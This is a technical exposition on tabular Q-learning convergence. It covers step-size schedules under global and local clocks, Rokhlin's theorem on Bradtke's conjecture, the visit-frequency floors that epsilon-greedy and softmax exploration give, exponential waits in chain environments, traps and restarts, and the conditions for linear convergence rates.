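A positive share is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the step size is again 1/t and the learner visits the pair only at prime-numbered steps. Primes make up 7.8% of the first million numbers and 5.1% of the first billion, and their share tends to zero. Yet the sum of 1/p over all primes p is infinite, a result that goes back to Euler, so the weight on the starting value still goes to zero, though slowly. It is about 4.1% after a million steps and 2.7% after a billion.

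For this schedule there is an exact test. Rearranging the sum of the applied step sizes gives

$$\sum_{\text{visits up to } T}\frac{1}{t} \;=\; \frac{n(T)}{T} + \sum_{t<T}\frac{n(t)}{t(t+1)}.$$

The first term on the right is at most 1, so the applied step sizes have an infinite sum exactly when the sum of n(t)/t² is infinite. That sum is infinite if the share n(t)/t shrinks like 1/ln t, as it does for the primes, but finite if the share shrinks like 1/(ln t)² or faster, for example like 1/√t. If the learner visits only at the perfect squares 4, 9, 16, …, exactly half of the starting value is never removed.

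Schedules that shrink more slowly than 1/t work with rarer visits, but only up to a point. If the step sizes never increase and their squares sum to S, then tα_t² is at most S, so α_t is at most √(S/t). If the learner visits a pair at most t^0.49 times in the first t steps, the kth visit comes no earlier than step k^2.04. Its step size is then at most √S/k^1.02, and these bounds have a finite sum. So no global schedule of this kind works when the number of visits falls below √t by even a small power of t. Every such schedule works when the pair gets a positive share of the visits, and between these two rates the answer depends on the schedule.

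The requirement that step sizes never increase is also a real restriction. Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, each with one action that leads to the other state, and the learner is in A at odd steps and in B at even steps. It then spends half its time on each pair. Suppose also that the step size is 1/t at even steps and 1/t² at odd steps, so that the full sequence has an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. From step 3 onwards, the step sizes for A sum to only 0.23, and π/4, or 79%, of the value its entry had before step 3 remains forever. The entry for B does not have this problem because its step sizes have an infinite sum.

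### Bradtke's conjecture and Rokhlin's theorem

In his 1994 PhD thesis at the University of Massachusetts, Steven Bradtke conjectured that if a global schedule satisfies the Robbins-Monro conditions, then so do the step sizes applied to each pair. His setting was somewhat different because it involved function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable weights. The conjecture is false for arbitrary visits, as the powers of two show, so the useful question is which learners and environments make it true.

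Rokhlin (2018), in *Robbins-Monro Conditions for Persistent Exploration Learning Strategies*, reports an earlier partial answer by Csaba Szepesvári and Michael Littman, that the conjecture holds if the times between visits have a common upper bound or eventually follow exponential distributions with common parameters. The alternating schedule above, where the gap between visits is always two steps, shows that a common upper bound also requires a restriction on the step sizes. Rokhlin objects that such conditions are hard to verify and depend on the learner's strategy.

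Rokhlin's Theorem 2 replaces them with conditions that one can check from the design of the learner and the structure of the environment. It also allows the step size to depend on both clocks at once. The local clock here counts visits to the current state, whichever action the learner took, and not visits to the state-action pair. The assumptions are:

- The environment is finite and communicating, and exploration is persistent.
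- The step size at step t is 1/φ(t, m), where m is the number of visits so far to the current state. The function φ does not decrease when either t or m increases.
- Along the diagonal, where the two clocks show the same number, the Robbins-Monro conditions hold:

$$\sum_{t}\frac{1}{\varphi(t,t)}=\infty, \qquad \sum_{t}\frac{1}{\varphi(t,t)^2}<\infty.$$

With probability one, the step sizes applied to every state-action pair therefore satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions, so Q-learning converges by the classical theorem.

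Conditions on the diagonal are enough because a state's visit count m is never more than the step count t. The step size is therefore at least 1/φ(t,t), and this lower bound gives the infinite sum of step sizes. The jth visit to a state also cannot come before step j, so the step size at that visit is at most 1/φ(j,j), and the sum of the squared step sizes is finite.

To show that the step sizes have an infinite sum, Rokhlin also needs enough visits. In a communicating environment with persistent exploration, the expected number of visits to any state within some fixed number of steps exceeds a fixed positive constant, whatever has happened before. If we divide time into blocks of that length, the expected total of the step sizes applied to a pair within a block, given the history so far, is at least a constant times 1/φ(t,t), where t is the end of the block. These lower bounds have an infinite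 sum over the blocks, so the expected totals do too. By a version of the Borel-Cantelli lemma, the actual totals then also have an infinite sum with probability one. The next section uses the same bound on expected visits to derive a positive lower limit on the share of visits.

Rokhlin's theorem allows a step size of 1/√(tm) for the m-th visit to a state, made at step t. A tenth visit at step 1,000 then has a step size of 1/100, between the 1/1,000 of a global clock and the 1/10 of a local one. More generally, the step size may be a constant times 1/(t^p m^q), where p and q are positive and their sum is above ½ and at most 1.

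If φ depends on t alone, the clock is purely global, and the theorem confirms Bradtke's conjecture for communicating environments, persistent exploration and step sizes that never increase. Rokhlin calls this a partial confirmation. The theorem does not cover learners whose exploration dies away, which need joint conditions on the step sizes and the exploration probabilities. The condition that step sizes never increase cannot simply be dropped either, since the environment that alternates between A and B is a counterexample that meets all the other conditions.

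The step from a global step-size schedule to individual state-action pairs is easy to overlook. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves that Q-learning converges with a global clock and a fixed behaviour policy, using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. An earlier project had formalised Dvoretzky's theorem, a classical result on stochastic approximation, and its author thought a proof for Q-learning was very close. Zhang disagreed. Convergence would follow easily with a local clock, but with a global clock one must first prove that the step sizes applied to each pair sum to infinity. Zhang calls this "highly nontrivial to formalize" and instead based the proof on the Robbins-Siegmund theorem.

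### Why unequal shares do not upset discounted learning

A positive share ensures that every entry keeps moving, but with a global clock the entries move at different speeds. For discounted problems this does no harm. Take TD evaluation of a fixed policy, and let x(s) be the error in the value of state s. With a global clock and small step sizes, the errors follow on average the differential equation

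$$\frac{dx(s)}{d\tau} = d(s)\Big[\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s)\,x(s') - x(s)\Big],$$

where d(s) is the long-run frequency of state s, P(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, and τ measures time by the sum of the step sizes. A local clock gives the same equation without d(s).

When x(s) is the largest error, the average over next states cannot exceed it. The bracket is then at most −(1−γ) times x(s), so the error falls at a rate of at least d(s)(1−γ) per unit of τ. A positive d(s) therefore affects only how fast the error falls. If d(s) is zero, the error does not change under the equation, which is roughly what happens to the entry that the learner visits at powers of two.

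Antrobius and Zhang know of no algorithm for discounted problems that converges with a local clock but diverges with a global one. Their comparison assumes that every state has a positive stationary frequency, so the example with visits at powers of two does not contradict it. They do find such a difference in a method for average rewards, where there is no contraction.

### Borkar's requirement of comparable frequencies

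Average-reward methods are also the main reason some analyses assume a positive frequency even with a local clock. Vivek Borkar introduced the conditions in his 1998 work on asynchronous stochastic approximation, and Yu, Wan and Sutton (2024) state a modern version in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. It requires the lower limit of n(t)/t for every entry to be at least some Δ > 0 that is the same in every run. An entry can have at most t updates in t steps, so in the long run no entry can receive more than about 1/Δ times as many updates as another.

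A further condition compares how much correction two entries receive over a stretch of steps. The stretch starts at step t and lasts until the schedule α_t, α_{t+1}, … adds up to a fixed x. For every x, the ratio between the sums of the local-clock step sizes applied to the two entries during this stretch must approach a limit as t grows.

With the schedule 1/k, the stretch runs from t to about eˣt. An entry with limiting frequency r goes from about rt updates to about reˣt, so its step sizes over the stretch add up to about ln(eˣ) = x for any positive r. The ratio therefore tends to 1, even when the learner updates one entry 1% of the time and another half of the time. In the pattern of doubling blocks, however, the total keeps fluctuating with the share of visits, so a positive lower limit on that share does not by itself guarantee the condition.

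A positive long-run frequency is meant to make one-at-a-time updating behave, on average, like updating all entries together. *Lagrangian Index Policy for Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (2024) reports that, for a table with d entries, the estimates follow the same path as in synchronous updating, slowed down by a factor of d. It also gives a practical reason to use local clocks, which count the visits to each entry, when several processors update different entries. With a global clock, a slow processor falls further behind because the step sizes shrink while it waits. Counting visits usually adds little computation.

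*On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains why average-reward methods need these restrictions when discounted Q-learning does not. The average-reward operator is generally not a contraction, and applying it to two tables may even increase the largest difference between them. Discounted Q-learning can use a much wider range of step sizes and updating orders, as Tsitsiklis's proof showed.

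### Two similar conditions for policy updates

*Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2021) studies methods that adjust a policy directly, instead of deriving it from a table of values, when the exact values of the current policy are known. At step t, the update in state s has weight α_t d_t(s), where d_t is the distribution of states chosen for updating. In standard policy-gradient methods, d_t depends on how often the current policy visits each state, so the weight can shrink quickly in states the policy avoids.

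For two common ways of representing a policy, they prove that the values converge to the optimal ones if the weights in every state sum to infinity. The condition is also necessary, in the sense that if the sum is finite in some state, the policy never becomes optimal for some rewards. There is no condition on the squares of the weights, because exact values contain no noise.

A positive long-run frequency guarantees a rate of convergence. Softmax policies make each action's probability proportional to the exponential of an adjustable number. For these policies, if the optimal policy is unique, the remaining loss in value is eventually at most a constant divided by the sum of the weights. If the weights have a positive limiting average in every state that the optimal policy visits, this sum grows in proportion to the number of steps t, and the loss falls at least as fast as 1/t. If the weights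 shrink like 1/t, the sum is still infinite, but the bound falls only like 1/ln t, so squaring the number of steps only halves it. In their experiments on very hard planning tasks, an infinite sum alone did not lead to convergence in a reasonable time, and they recommend choosing the updates so that the sum grows linearly.

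## How does epsilon-greedy exploration supply that frequency, and when does it fail to?

An epsilon-greedy learner takes a uniformly random action with probability ε, and otherwise the action with the highest entry in the table. Singh and colleagues give the probability of each non-greedy action as ε/|A| and that of the greedy action as 1 − ε + ε/|A|, where |A| is the number of available actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the non-greedy action has probability 0.05 and the greedy one 0.95. Every action therefore has a probability of at least ε/|A| at every step, so exploration is persistent as long as ε stays fixed.

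This floor applies only to the actions in the learner's current state. Whether the learner keeps returning to every state also depends on the environment. Singh and colleagues prove by contradiction that it does if the environment is communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. If the set of states visited infinitely often left some states out, some action in one of its states would lead outside the set with positive probability. The learner would take that action infinitely often, so it would also enter the outside state infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

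The proof gives no frequency. For that we need Rokhlin's argument, which bounds the share of steps that the learner spends in each state.

### From a floor on actions to a floor on states

At each step, an epsilon-greedy learner explores with probability ε, picking uniformly at random among all the actions. Whether it explores does not depend on the table or on anything that has happened before.

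Suppose the learner is in state x. With probability εʲ it explores at each of the next j steps, and during those steps it moves exactly like a learner that always acts at random. Let Uʲ(x,y) be the probability that such a random learner, starting in x, is in y after j steps. Then, whatever the history and whatever the table contains,

$$\Pr(\text{in } y \text{ after } j \text{ steps} \mid \text{history}) \;\ge\; \varepsilon^{j}\,U^{j}(x,y).$$

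The cases in which the learner acts greedily at least once can only add to the left-hand side.

In a communicating environment, random actions can lead from any state to any other and back. So there is a number n, no larger than the number of states, such that the random learner starting from x has a positive chance of visiting y within n steps, for every x and y, including x = y. Its expected number of visits to y in those n steps is U(x,y) + U²(x,y) + … + Uⁿ(x,y). Let δ be the smallest value of this sum over all x and y. Both n and δ depend only on the environment.

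Adding up the inequality for j = 1 to n, and using εʲ ≥ εⁿ, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{visits to } y \text{ in the next } n \text{ steps} \mid \text{history}] \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{n}\varepsilon^{j}\,U^{j}(x,y) \;\ge\; \varepsilon^{n}\delta.$$

This is Rokhlin's Lemma 1 for the epsilon-greedy case. His version covers any exploration that gives every action a probability of at least c, and has c|A| in place of ε.

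To get from expected visits to a long-run share, cut time into blocks of n steps. Given everything that happened before a block, the expected number of visits to y during it is at least εⁿδ. The actual number differs from the expected one by a random amount that is zero on average and at most n in size. By the law of large numbers for such sequences, the average of these differences over many blocks tends to zero with probability one. In the long run the learner therefore makes at least εⁿδ visits to y per block. If N_t(y) counts its visits to y in the first t steps, then

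$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\frac{N_t(y)}{t} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon^{n}\delta}{n}.$$

At each visit the learner takes any given action with probability at least ε/|A|, whatever happened before. The same law of large numbers then gives every state-action pair a long-run share of at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^{n}\delta}{n}.$$

In the two-state example this bound is exact. A random action leads to either state with probability ½, so n = 1 and δ = ½. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 for each state and 0.0025 for each pair. Once the learner has found the best plan, which is to get to B and stay there, it leaves B only when it explores and picks "move". It therefore spends 5% of all steps in A, and stays in A on 0.25% of all steps.

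### Why a changing greedy action does no harm

Each update can change which action is greedy, so the learner's next action depends, through the table, on its whole past. Its path is therefore not a Markov chain on the states, and we cannot use the stationary frequencies that a fixed policy would have. Rokhlin avoids the need for them by counting only the stretches in which the learner explores at every step. The inequality would still hold if an adversary who knew the entire history chose all the greedy actions.

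The conclusion is weaker because the share of visits has a positive lower limit but need not converge, since the greedy action might switch back and forth forever. For a global clock with step sizes that never increase, the positive lower limit is enough, as the previous section showed.

Nanda and Chen point out that some earlier finite-time analyses of Q-learning with changing policies assumed that every policy visits every state with a frequency bounded away from zero. Epsilon-greedy policies with a fixed ε in a communicating environment don't need this assumption, because the bound follows from the minimum probability they give each action.

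### Five states in a row

The bound is positive but can be tiny. For example, a learner might face five states in a row, with two actions in each, deterministic transitions and rewards, and γ = 0.9. "Left" gives a reward of 0.1 and returns the learner to state 1. "Right" gives 0 and moves it one state on, except in state 5, where it gives 1 and returns the learner to state 1. From state 1, always going right has a discounted return of 1.60, compared with 1.00 for always going left, so the best policy is to go right everywhere.

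A learner that starts with a table of zeros soon prefers "left". Its entries for "left" approach 1.0. Its entries for "right" in states 1 to 4 approach 0.9 because, in its experience so far, going right only delays the next "left" by a step. The entry for "right" in state 5 stays at 0 until the learner tries it.

The table shows the share of steps spent in each state under uniformly random action choice and under ε-greedy choice with ε = 0.1, where the same action is greedy in every state.

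| | ε = 0.1, "left" greedy | Uniform choice | ε = 0.1, "right" greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| State 2 | 0.048 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| State 3 | 0.0024 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| State 4 | 0.00012 | 0.065 | 0.19 |
| State 5 | 0.0000059 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| Rarest pair | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Average steps to the first five "rights" in a row | 3.4 million | 62 | 6 |

While "left" looks best, reaching each further state requires another exploratory "right", which has a probability of only 0.05. The learner goes right in state 5 on about three steps in ten million. It takes 3.4 million steps on average to choose "right" five times in a row, and one learner in twenty still hasn't done so after ten million. A learner that chooses uniformly at random takes 62 steps on average.

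In Rokhlin's bound, n is 5 because the slowest trip, from state 5 back to itself, takes one step to the start and then four "rights". A random learner makes this trip in five steps with probability 1/16, the smallest of the sums, so δ = 1/16. The guaranteed share is then 0.1⁵/(16 × 5), or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, for a state and about 6 × 10⁻⁹ for a state-action pair.

The true share of the rarest pair is about 48 times larger than the bound. The bound requires all five steps to be exploratory, although the step out of state 5 leads back to the start whatever the learner does, and this lowers the bound by a factor of ten. It also allows for only one attempt per block of five steps. A learner that is nearly always in state 1 can begin an attempt at almost every step, which accounts for most of the remaining factor of five. The true share, 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, is the worst case for this environment, since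 no choice of greedy actions could make any pair rarer.

In this example, the rarest pair's share of steps rises from 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.9% as the table converges to Q\* and "right" becomes the greedy action in every state. The small initial share determines how long that takes. If going right in state 5 gave a reward of 0.05 instead of 1, "left" would be the best action in every state, and the rarest pair's share would stay at 3.0 × 10⁻⁷.

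### How the frequency falls with depth

Adding states to the row lengthens the wait exponentially:

| States in the row | Uniform choice | ε = 0.1 while "left" looks best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 steps | 8,400 steps |
| 5 | 62 | 3.4 million |
| 10 | 2,046 | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

At a million steps per second, the learner with ε = 0.1 would need about four months to complete the ten-state row once. Raising ε helps, but even if the learner chooses actions uniformly at random, the time roughly doubles with each extra state.

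Whitehead (1991) analysed this problem in tasks with deterministic actions where the only reward comes on entering a goal state. If the Q-table starts at zero, it stays at zero until the learner first reaches the goal, so the learner wanders at random until then. Whitehead considered environments where the probability that a random action leads away from the goal is the same in almost every state, as is the probability that it leads towards the goal. If a random action is more likely to lead away than towards, the expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal.

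Even a small imbalance makes the time grow exponentially with depth. When 55% of these actions lead away from the goal and 45% lead towards it, each extra step of depth multiplies the time by about 1.22 in the long run, and ten extra steps multiply it by more than seven. Whitehead expected many interesting tasks to have this kind of imbalance. For example, a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random will make far more useless or harmful moves than helpful ones.

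In the row of five states, the learner is held back both because a single "left" undoes all its progress and because its own table favours "left". To separate the two effects, suppose that "left" moves the learner back by only one state, and leaves it in place in state 1. A learner that chooses at random then completes the row in 30 steps on average, and a row of 20 states in 420 steps instead of 2.1 million. But with ε = 0.1 and "left" greedy, the five-state row still takes 2.9 million steps on average. The preference for "left" is therefore enough on its own to make visits to the far end exponentially rare as the row gets longer.

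Later work mostly uses a harsher version. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a set of theory notes, describes the "combination lock", in which one action in each state leads to the next state and the other ends the attempt. A learner that does not adapt its exploration has to guess the whole sequence at once. The notes contrast this with bandits, problems with only one state, where epsilon-greedy is somewhat inefficient but still useful. With only one state, the learner needs no sequence of actions to reach a state-action pair, so every pair gets a share of at least ε/|A|. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a similar chain and compares it to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is notorious for its rare rewards.

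*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) gives a general bound on the number of episodes in which an epsilon-greedy learner follows a poor policy. When each episode has K steps, the bound grows in the worst case like (|A|/ε)ᴷ, where |A| is the number of actions. For two actions, ε = 0.1 and five steps, this is 20⁵, or 3.2 million, close to the wait in the five-state example.

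### When the frequency is not so small

Epsilon-greedy exploration nevertheless works well on many tasks, and practitioners often choose it for its simplicity. Dann and colleagues give two reasons for this success. In some environments, random actions spread the learner over the states about as widely as any policy could, so no state-action pair is rare. In others, the rewards let the learner improve in steps, by finding a better policy close to its current one, so it doesn't have to discover the best policy all at once.

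Suppose that "right" gave a reward of 0.2 in states 1 to 4 of the five-state row. One exploratory "right" in state 1, followed by "left", would be worth 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, more than the 1.0 for always going left. The learner would start going right in state 1, and could then make the same discovery in state 2. It would need several discoveries that each take one exploratory action, instead of five exploratory actions in a row.

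The starting table matters as well. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) argues, in response to the exponential results, that the same learning methods become tractable after a simple change in how the task is represented or the table is initialised. In the five-state row, every entry can start at 10, which is more than any policy can earn, and the step size can safely be 1 because nothing in this environment is random. Each update then tends to lower the entry the learner has just used, so untried actions look better than tried ones. Even with no random actions and every tie broken in favour of "left", the learner first goes right in state 5 at step 25.

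Optimistic starting values make the first visits come sooner, but they do not raise the guaranteed long-run share of visits, because their effect fades as the table converges. They are also less reliable when outcomes are random, because a few unlucky results can push a good action's entry below the others. After that, only random exploration will bring the learner back to it.

Epsilon-greedy exploration is undirected, meaning that it uses only the current state. Directed exploration seeks out interesting parts of the environment, such as the least visited states. *Efficient Exploration*, a set of lecture notes from the Technion, makes this distinction, drawing on a 1992 survey by Sebastian Thrun.

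*Variance Driven Exploration* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested several learners, each with a fixed number of steps, on RiverSwim, a standard chain in which the large reward lies upstream. Several of the methods, including epsilon-greedy Q-learning, got worse rapidly as the chain grew longer. The paper's own method, which prefers actions whose outcomes are noisy and matter most to the final choice, stayed close to optimal at every length tested.

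### States out of reach

A small share is still positive, but if the environment is not communicating, some pairs can have a share of exactly zero, as Section 2 showed. Rokhlin's bound then fails at its first step, because for some x and y, Uʲ(x,y) is zero for every j and no suitable n exists.

For the communicating condition, Nanda and Chen require a single policy that connects all the states, while Luong and colleagues require that, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in finite expected time. The two definitions are equivalent in finite environments, because a policy that chooses actions at random can follow any route that another policy can.

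When the possible transitions are known, the condition can be checked on a graph with an arrow from one state to another whenever some action can lead there. The condition holds if every state can be reached from every other by following arrows. A standard graph algorithm tests this in time proportional to the number of states and arrows.

When the condition fails, an epsilon-greedy learner eventually enters a group of states that no action leaves and that are all reachable from one another. Rokhlin's argument still applies inside this group, so every pair there gets a positive share of the visits. The entries there also converge to the right values, since their targets never use an entry from outside. The learner visits all other pairs only finitely many times. Rifanti, Aryati and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning as a feedback control mechanism in deterministic systems*, likewise guarantee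 infinitely many visits only to the pairs in the region to which the system keeps returning.

If the learner can always reach such a trap, persistent exploration guarantees that it will eventually fall in. Suppose that each "right" in state 3 of the five-state row has a 1% chance of dropping the learner into a pit, a sixth state from which no action leads out. With ε = 0.1 and "left" greedy, the learner falls in after roughly 800,000 steps on average. It has about a 20% chance of completing the row at least once before falling. If it does not, the entry for "right" in state 5 keeps its starting value forever.

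Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, describe traps in terms of *end components*. Their learner has no discount factor and tries to maximise its chance of reaching a target. An end component is a set of state-action pairs that a learner can use to stay among their states forever and to get from any of those states to any other, without using other pairs. Chang and Bansal assume that the non-terminal states contain no end components, and write that an end component there would trap an epsilon-greedy learner forever.

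That is true only of an end component that no available action leaves. In the two-state example, staying in A is an end component because it leads back to A, but an epsilon-greedy learner still gets out because it eventually tries "move". A communicating environment is itself one large end component, which the learner doesn't need to leave. Whether the learner keeps visiting every state it has to learn about therefore depends on whether some group of states excludes any of them and has no action leading out.

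Chang and Bansal need their stronger assumption for a different reason. Without discounting, their contraction comes from the expected time until an episode ends, and an end component would let some policy keep the episode from ever ending.

### What restarts do

Many tasks come in episodes, after which the learner returns to a start state. A restart works like an extra transition from the end of an episode to the start. If every state can be reached from the start and every episode eventually ends, the learner can get from any state to any other by finishing one episode and beginning the next. The task with restarts is then communicating, even if the environment without them is not.

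A time limit ends an episode even inside a trap. If the learner in the example with the pit goes back to state 1 after every 100 steps, a fall traps it only for the rest of that episode, and every pair again gets a positive share of the steps. But the limit must be long enough for the learner to try every pair. With a limit of four steps, it could never go right in state 5, because that would be its fifth step at the earliest. Chang and Bansal's proof for one version of their algorithm requires a limit at least as large as the number of non-terminal states, and they used roughly ten times that number in their experiments.

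Their update at a time limit is also worth copying. The last target still includes the estimated value of the state the learner has reached, as it would if the episode had continued. Treating the time limit as a real ending would leave out the future rewards from that state, and the learner would learn wrong values.

Restarts can also make a learner visit rare states much more often, if it would otherwise drift far away from them. For example, suppose the learner in Whitehead's random search starts ten steps from the goal, with a 45% chance of stepping towards it and a 55% chance of stepping away. If the farthest state is 100 steps from the goal, the learner needs about 25 billion steps on average to reach the goal. If it restarts every ten steps, it succeeds in one attempt out of 2,900 and needs about 29,000 steps, however large the environment is.

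The time needed still grows exponentially with the distance from the start to the goal. To make it grow only in proportion to that distance, Whitehead combined restarts with an outside critic that occasionally tells the learner whether its last action was good.

Restarts do little for the five-state row, where each "left" already takes the learner back to the start. Starting episodes in different places would help. If each episode lasted 100 steps and began with a state-action pair drawn at random from the ten in the row, every pair would get at least one step in a thousand on average, over 3,000 times the share of the rarest pair when "left" is greedy. This requires a simulator or some other way of putting the learner into a chosen state.

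### Boltzmann exploration at a fixed temperature

Rokhlin's argument requires only a positive lower bound on the probability of every action, so it also applies to other exploration methods. In *Boltzmann* or *softmax* exploration, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where the *temperature* τ is a positive constant. Actions with higher Q-values are more likely, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal.

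This rule has a floor because the entries stay bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the table starts between 0 and H, no two entries ever differ by more than H. The probability of every action is then at least

$$\frac{e^{-H/\tau}}{|A|}.$$

With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, this guarantee is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which satisfies the theorem but is zero in practice.

Softmax probabilities depend on how far apart the entries are. Epsilon-greedy uses only their order, so it gives an action slightly worse than the best the same probability as one that is much worse. In the five-state row with τ = 0.1, entries of 1.0 for "left" and 0.9 for "right" give "right" a softmax probability of 0.27, more than five times the 0.05 it has under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. In state 5, however, the untried "right" still has its starting value of 0, so its softmax probability is only 0.000045. That pair gets about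 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ of all steps, and the wait for its first visit is even longer than under epsilon-greedy. If the table started at 1 instead of 0, the pair's share would be about 0.002.

Mixing the two rules removes this dependence on the entries. Nanda and Chen analyse a learner that acts uniformly at random with probability ε and follows the softmax rule otherwise. Every action then has probability at least ε/|A| at any temperature, and the bound on the long-run share is the same as for epsilon-greedy.

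## What does a linear rate of convergence depend on?

If every state-action pair is visited with positive long-run frequency, the table converges, but this does not determine how fast. For a linear rate, the largest error must shrink by at least a fixed factor over each fixed number of steps, which requires the learner to keep updating every entry in the table at a steady pace.

### Counting rounds when nothing is random

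Suppose that rewards and transitions are deterministic and the step size α is constant. Let D be the largest error in the table at some moment. As Section 1 showed, an update then leaves the entry with an error of at most

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{old error} + \alpha\gamma D.$$

The old error is at most D, so the new one is at most cD, where

$$c = 1-\alpha(1-\gamma).$$

No error can rise above D, so this bound also applies to every later update. Once an entry's error has fallen to cD, it stays at or below that level. Its next error is at most (1−α)cD + αγD, which is no larger than cD because c is at least γ.

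Once the learner has updated every pair at least once, completing one *round*, the largest error is therefore at most cD. The next round lowers this bound to c²D, and so on. The bounds hold for any order of updates within a round, even if the learner updates some pairs more than once.

For γ = 0.9 and α = 1, c is 0.9, and 44 rounds reduce the largest error to a hundredth of its initial value. For α = 0.1, c is 0.99, and the same reduction takes 459 rounds. Without noise, a small step size only slows convergence.

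With α = 1, the error can reach zero. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) studies undiscounted tasks in which the learner receives a penalty for each step until it reaches a goal. The paper proves that the table becomes exactly right after finitely many steps if the learner keeps visiting every pair. In the two-state example, the error never reaches zero because the entry for staying in B is updated from its own value, so its error only halves at each visit.

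They also ran Q-learning 100 times on a grid maze for each of several exploration probabilities. With ε at 0.5 or below, no run learned the whole table correctly within the time allowed. With ε = 0.75, 76% of runs did, and with ε = 0.9 or 1 all of them did. Runs with ε = 0.9 took a third as long as runs with purely random exploration (ε = 1). However, the value of the starting state converged sooner when the learner explored less. A round has to include the rarest pair, but a learner that only needs a good route from one starting point doesn't need most of the table.

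### Equal shares without a linear rate

Some accounts of the deterministic theorem, such as the lecture notes of Riddle (1998), require a "nonzero frequency" of visits to each pair. This condition is enough for convergence but not for a linear rate.

In an example with two states, A and B, each state has one action, which leads to the other state, and a simulator can update either entry at any time. With α = 1, updating A sets its error to γ times B's error, and updating B does the reverse. Updating A again straight away changes nothing, because B's entry is still the same. If the simulator updates A once and B once, then A twice and B twice, then A three times and B three times, and so on, each entry gets half of the updates, but only the first update in each run of updates to the same entry reduces an error.

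If both errors start equal, the largest error after 2m blocks is γ^(2m−1) times its starting value. By then the simulator has made m(m+1) updates, so the error after t updates falls roughly like γ^(2√t). With γ = 0.9, it takes 507 updates to reduce the error to a hundredth of its starting value, 1,981 to a ten-thousandth and 4,423 to a millionth. If the simulator alternated between A and B at every update, these reductions would take 45, 89 and 133 updates.

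The visits in this example are evenly shared but the rounds get longer and longer. What matters for the rate is how the number of completed rounds grows with time. For α = 1:

| Visits | Rounds in t steps | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair at least once in every L steps | At least about t/L | γ^(t/L) |
| Alternating blocks of growing length | About 2√t | γ^(2√t) |
| One pair only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, … | About log₂ t | t^(log₂ γ) |

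Only the first pattern gives a linear rate. In the last pattern, the bound is about t^(−0.15) when γ = 0.9, and 44 rounds take 2⁴⁴ steps, or about 18 trillion.

*Asynchronous Iterations in Optimization* (2021) proves bounds of this kind for any map that shrinks the largest error, including when several processors work with out-of-date values. If each processor updates its entry at least once in any B+1 consecutive steps and no value it uses is more than D steps old, the error after t steps is at most γ^(t/(B+D+1)) times the starting error. If the gaps and delays can grow without limit, the process still converges, but not necessarily linearly. For example, when the values may be up to half as old as the run, the guaranteed rate is t^(log₂ γ), the same as in the last row of the table.

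A learner with a fixed behaviour policy can go arbitrarily long without visiting a pair, but its long gaps are rare enough. Suppose its path is an irreducible Markov chain, meaning it can get from any of the d pairs to any other, and let h be the largest expected number of steps from one pair to another. Whatever has happened so far, the chance of missing a given pair for the next 2h steps is at most ½, so the chance of missing it for 2hn steps is at most 2^(−n). If n is log₂(2d), rounded up, the chance of missing at least one of the d pairs in 2hn steps is at most ½.

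So each window of 2hn steps contains a complete round with probability at least 1/2. In the long run, at least half of the windows contain one, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to time and the rate is linear again.

### The average step and the noise floor

With random rewards and transitions, and a fixed behaviour policy, we can first look at what one step does on average. Suppose for now that every step draws its pair independently of the past, with probability μ(s,a). With probability 1−μ(s,a) the entry for (s,a) does not change. Given the current table, its expected new value is therefore

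$$\big(1-\alpha\mu(s,a)\big)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\mu(s,a)\,(TQ)(s,a).$$

Apply this map to two different tables. The first term contributes at most 1−αμ(s,a) times the largest difference between them, and the second at most αμ(s,a)γ times that difference, because T is a contraction. The total is 1−αμ(s,a)(1−γ), which is largest for the rarest pair. With α = 1, this averaged operator is a contraction with factor 1−μ_min(1−γ). With a general step size, the factor is

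$$1-\alpha\,\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma).$$

This agrees with the count of rounds, because each visit multiplies the bound on the pair's error by 1−α(1−γ), and the rarest pair is visited on only a fraction μ_min of the steps.

The table does not follow its average exactly, so a bound on the actual error also has to deal with the noise. Carolyn Beck and Rayadurgam Srikant gave an early bound of this kind for constant step sizes in 2012. Lee and colleagues later proved a bound with the decay factor above for the running average of all the tables so far. Lee (2022), in *Final Iteration Convergence Bound of Q-Learning*, did the same for the latest table, which is what people normally use. Writing ρ for the decay factor, that bound has the form

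$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Q_t-Q^*\|_\infty \;\le\; C_1\sqrt{\alpha} \;+\; C_2\,\rho^{\,t} \;+\; C_3\,\rho^{\,t/2},$$

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on the environment and the visiting frequencies. The first term is the noise floor. The last term falls at only half the speed of the second, so the proven rate is in fact slower than the averaged factor suggests.

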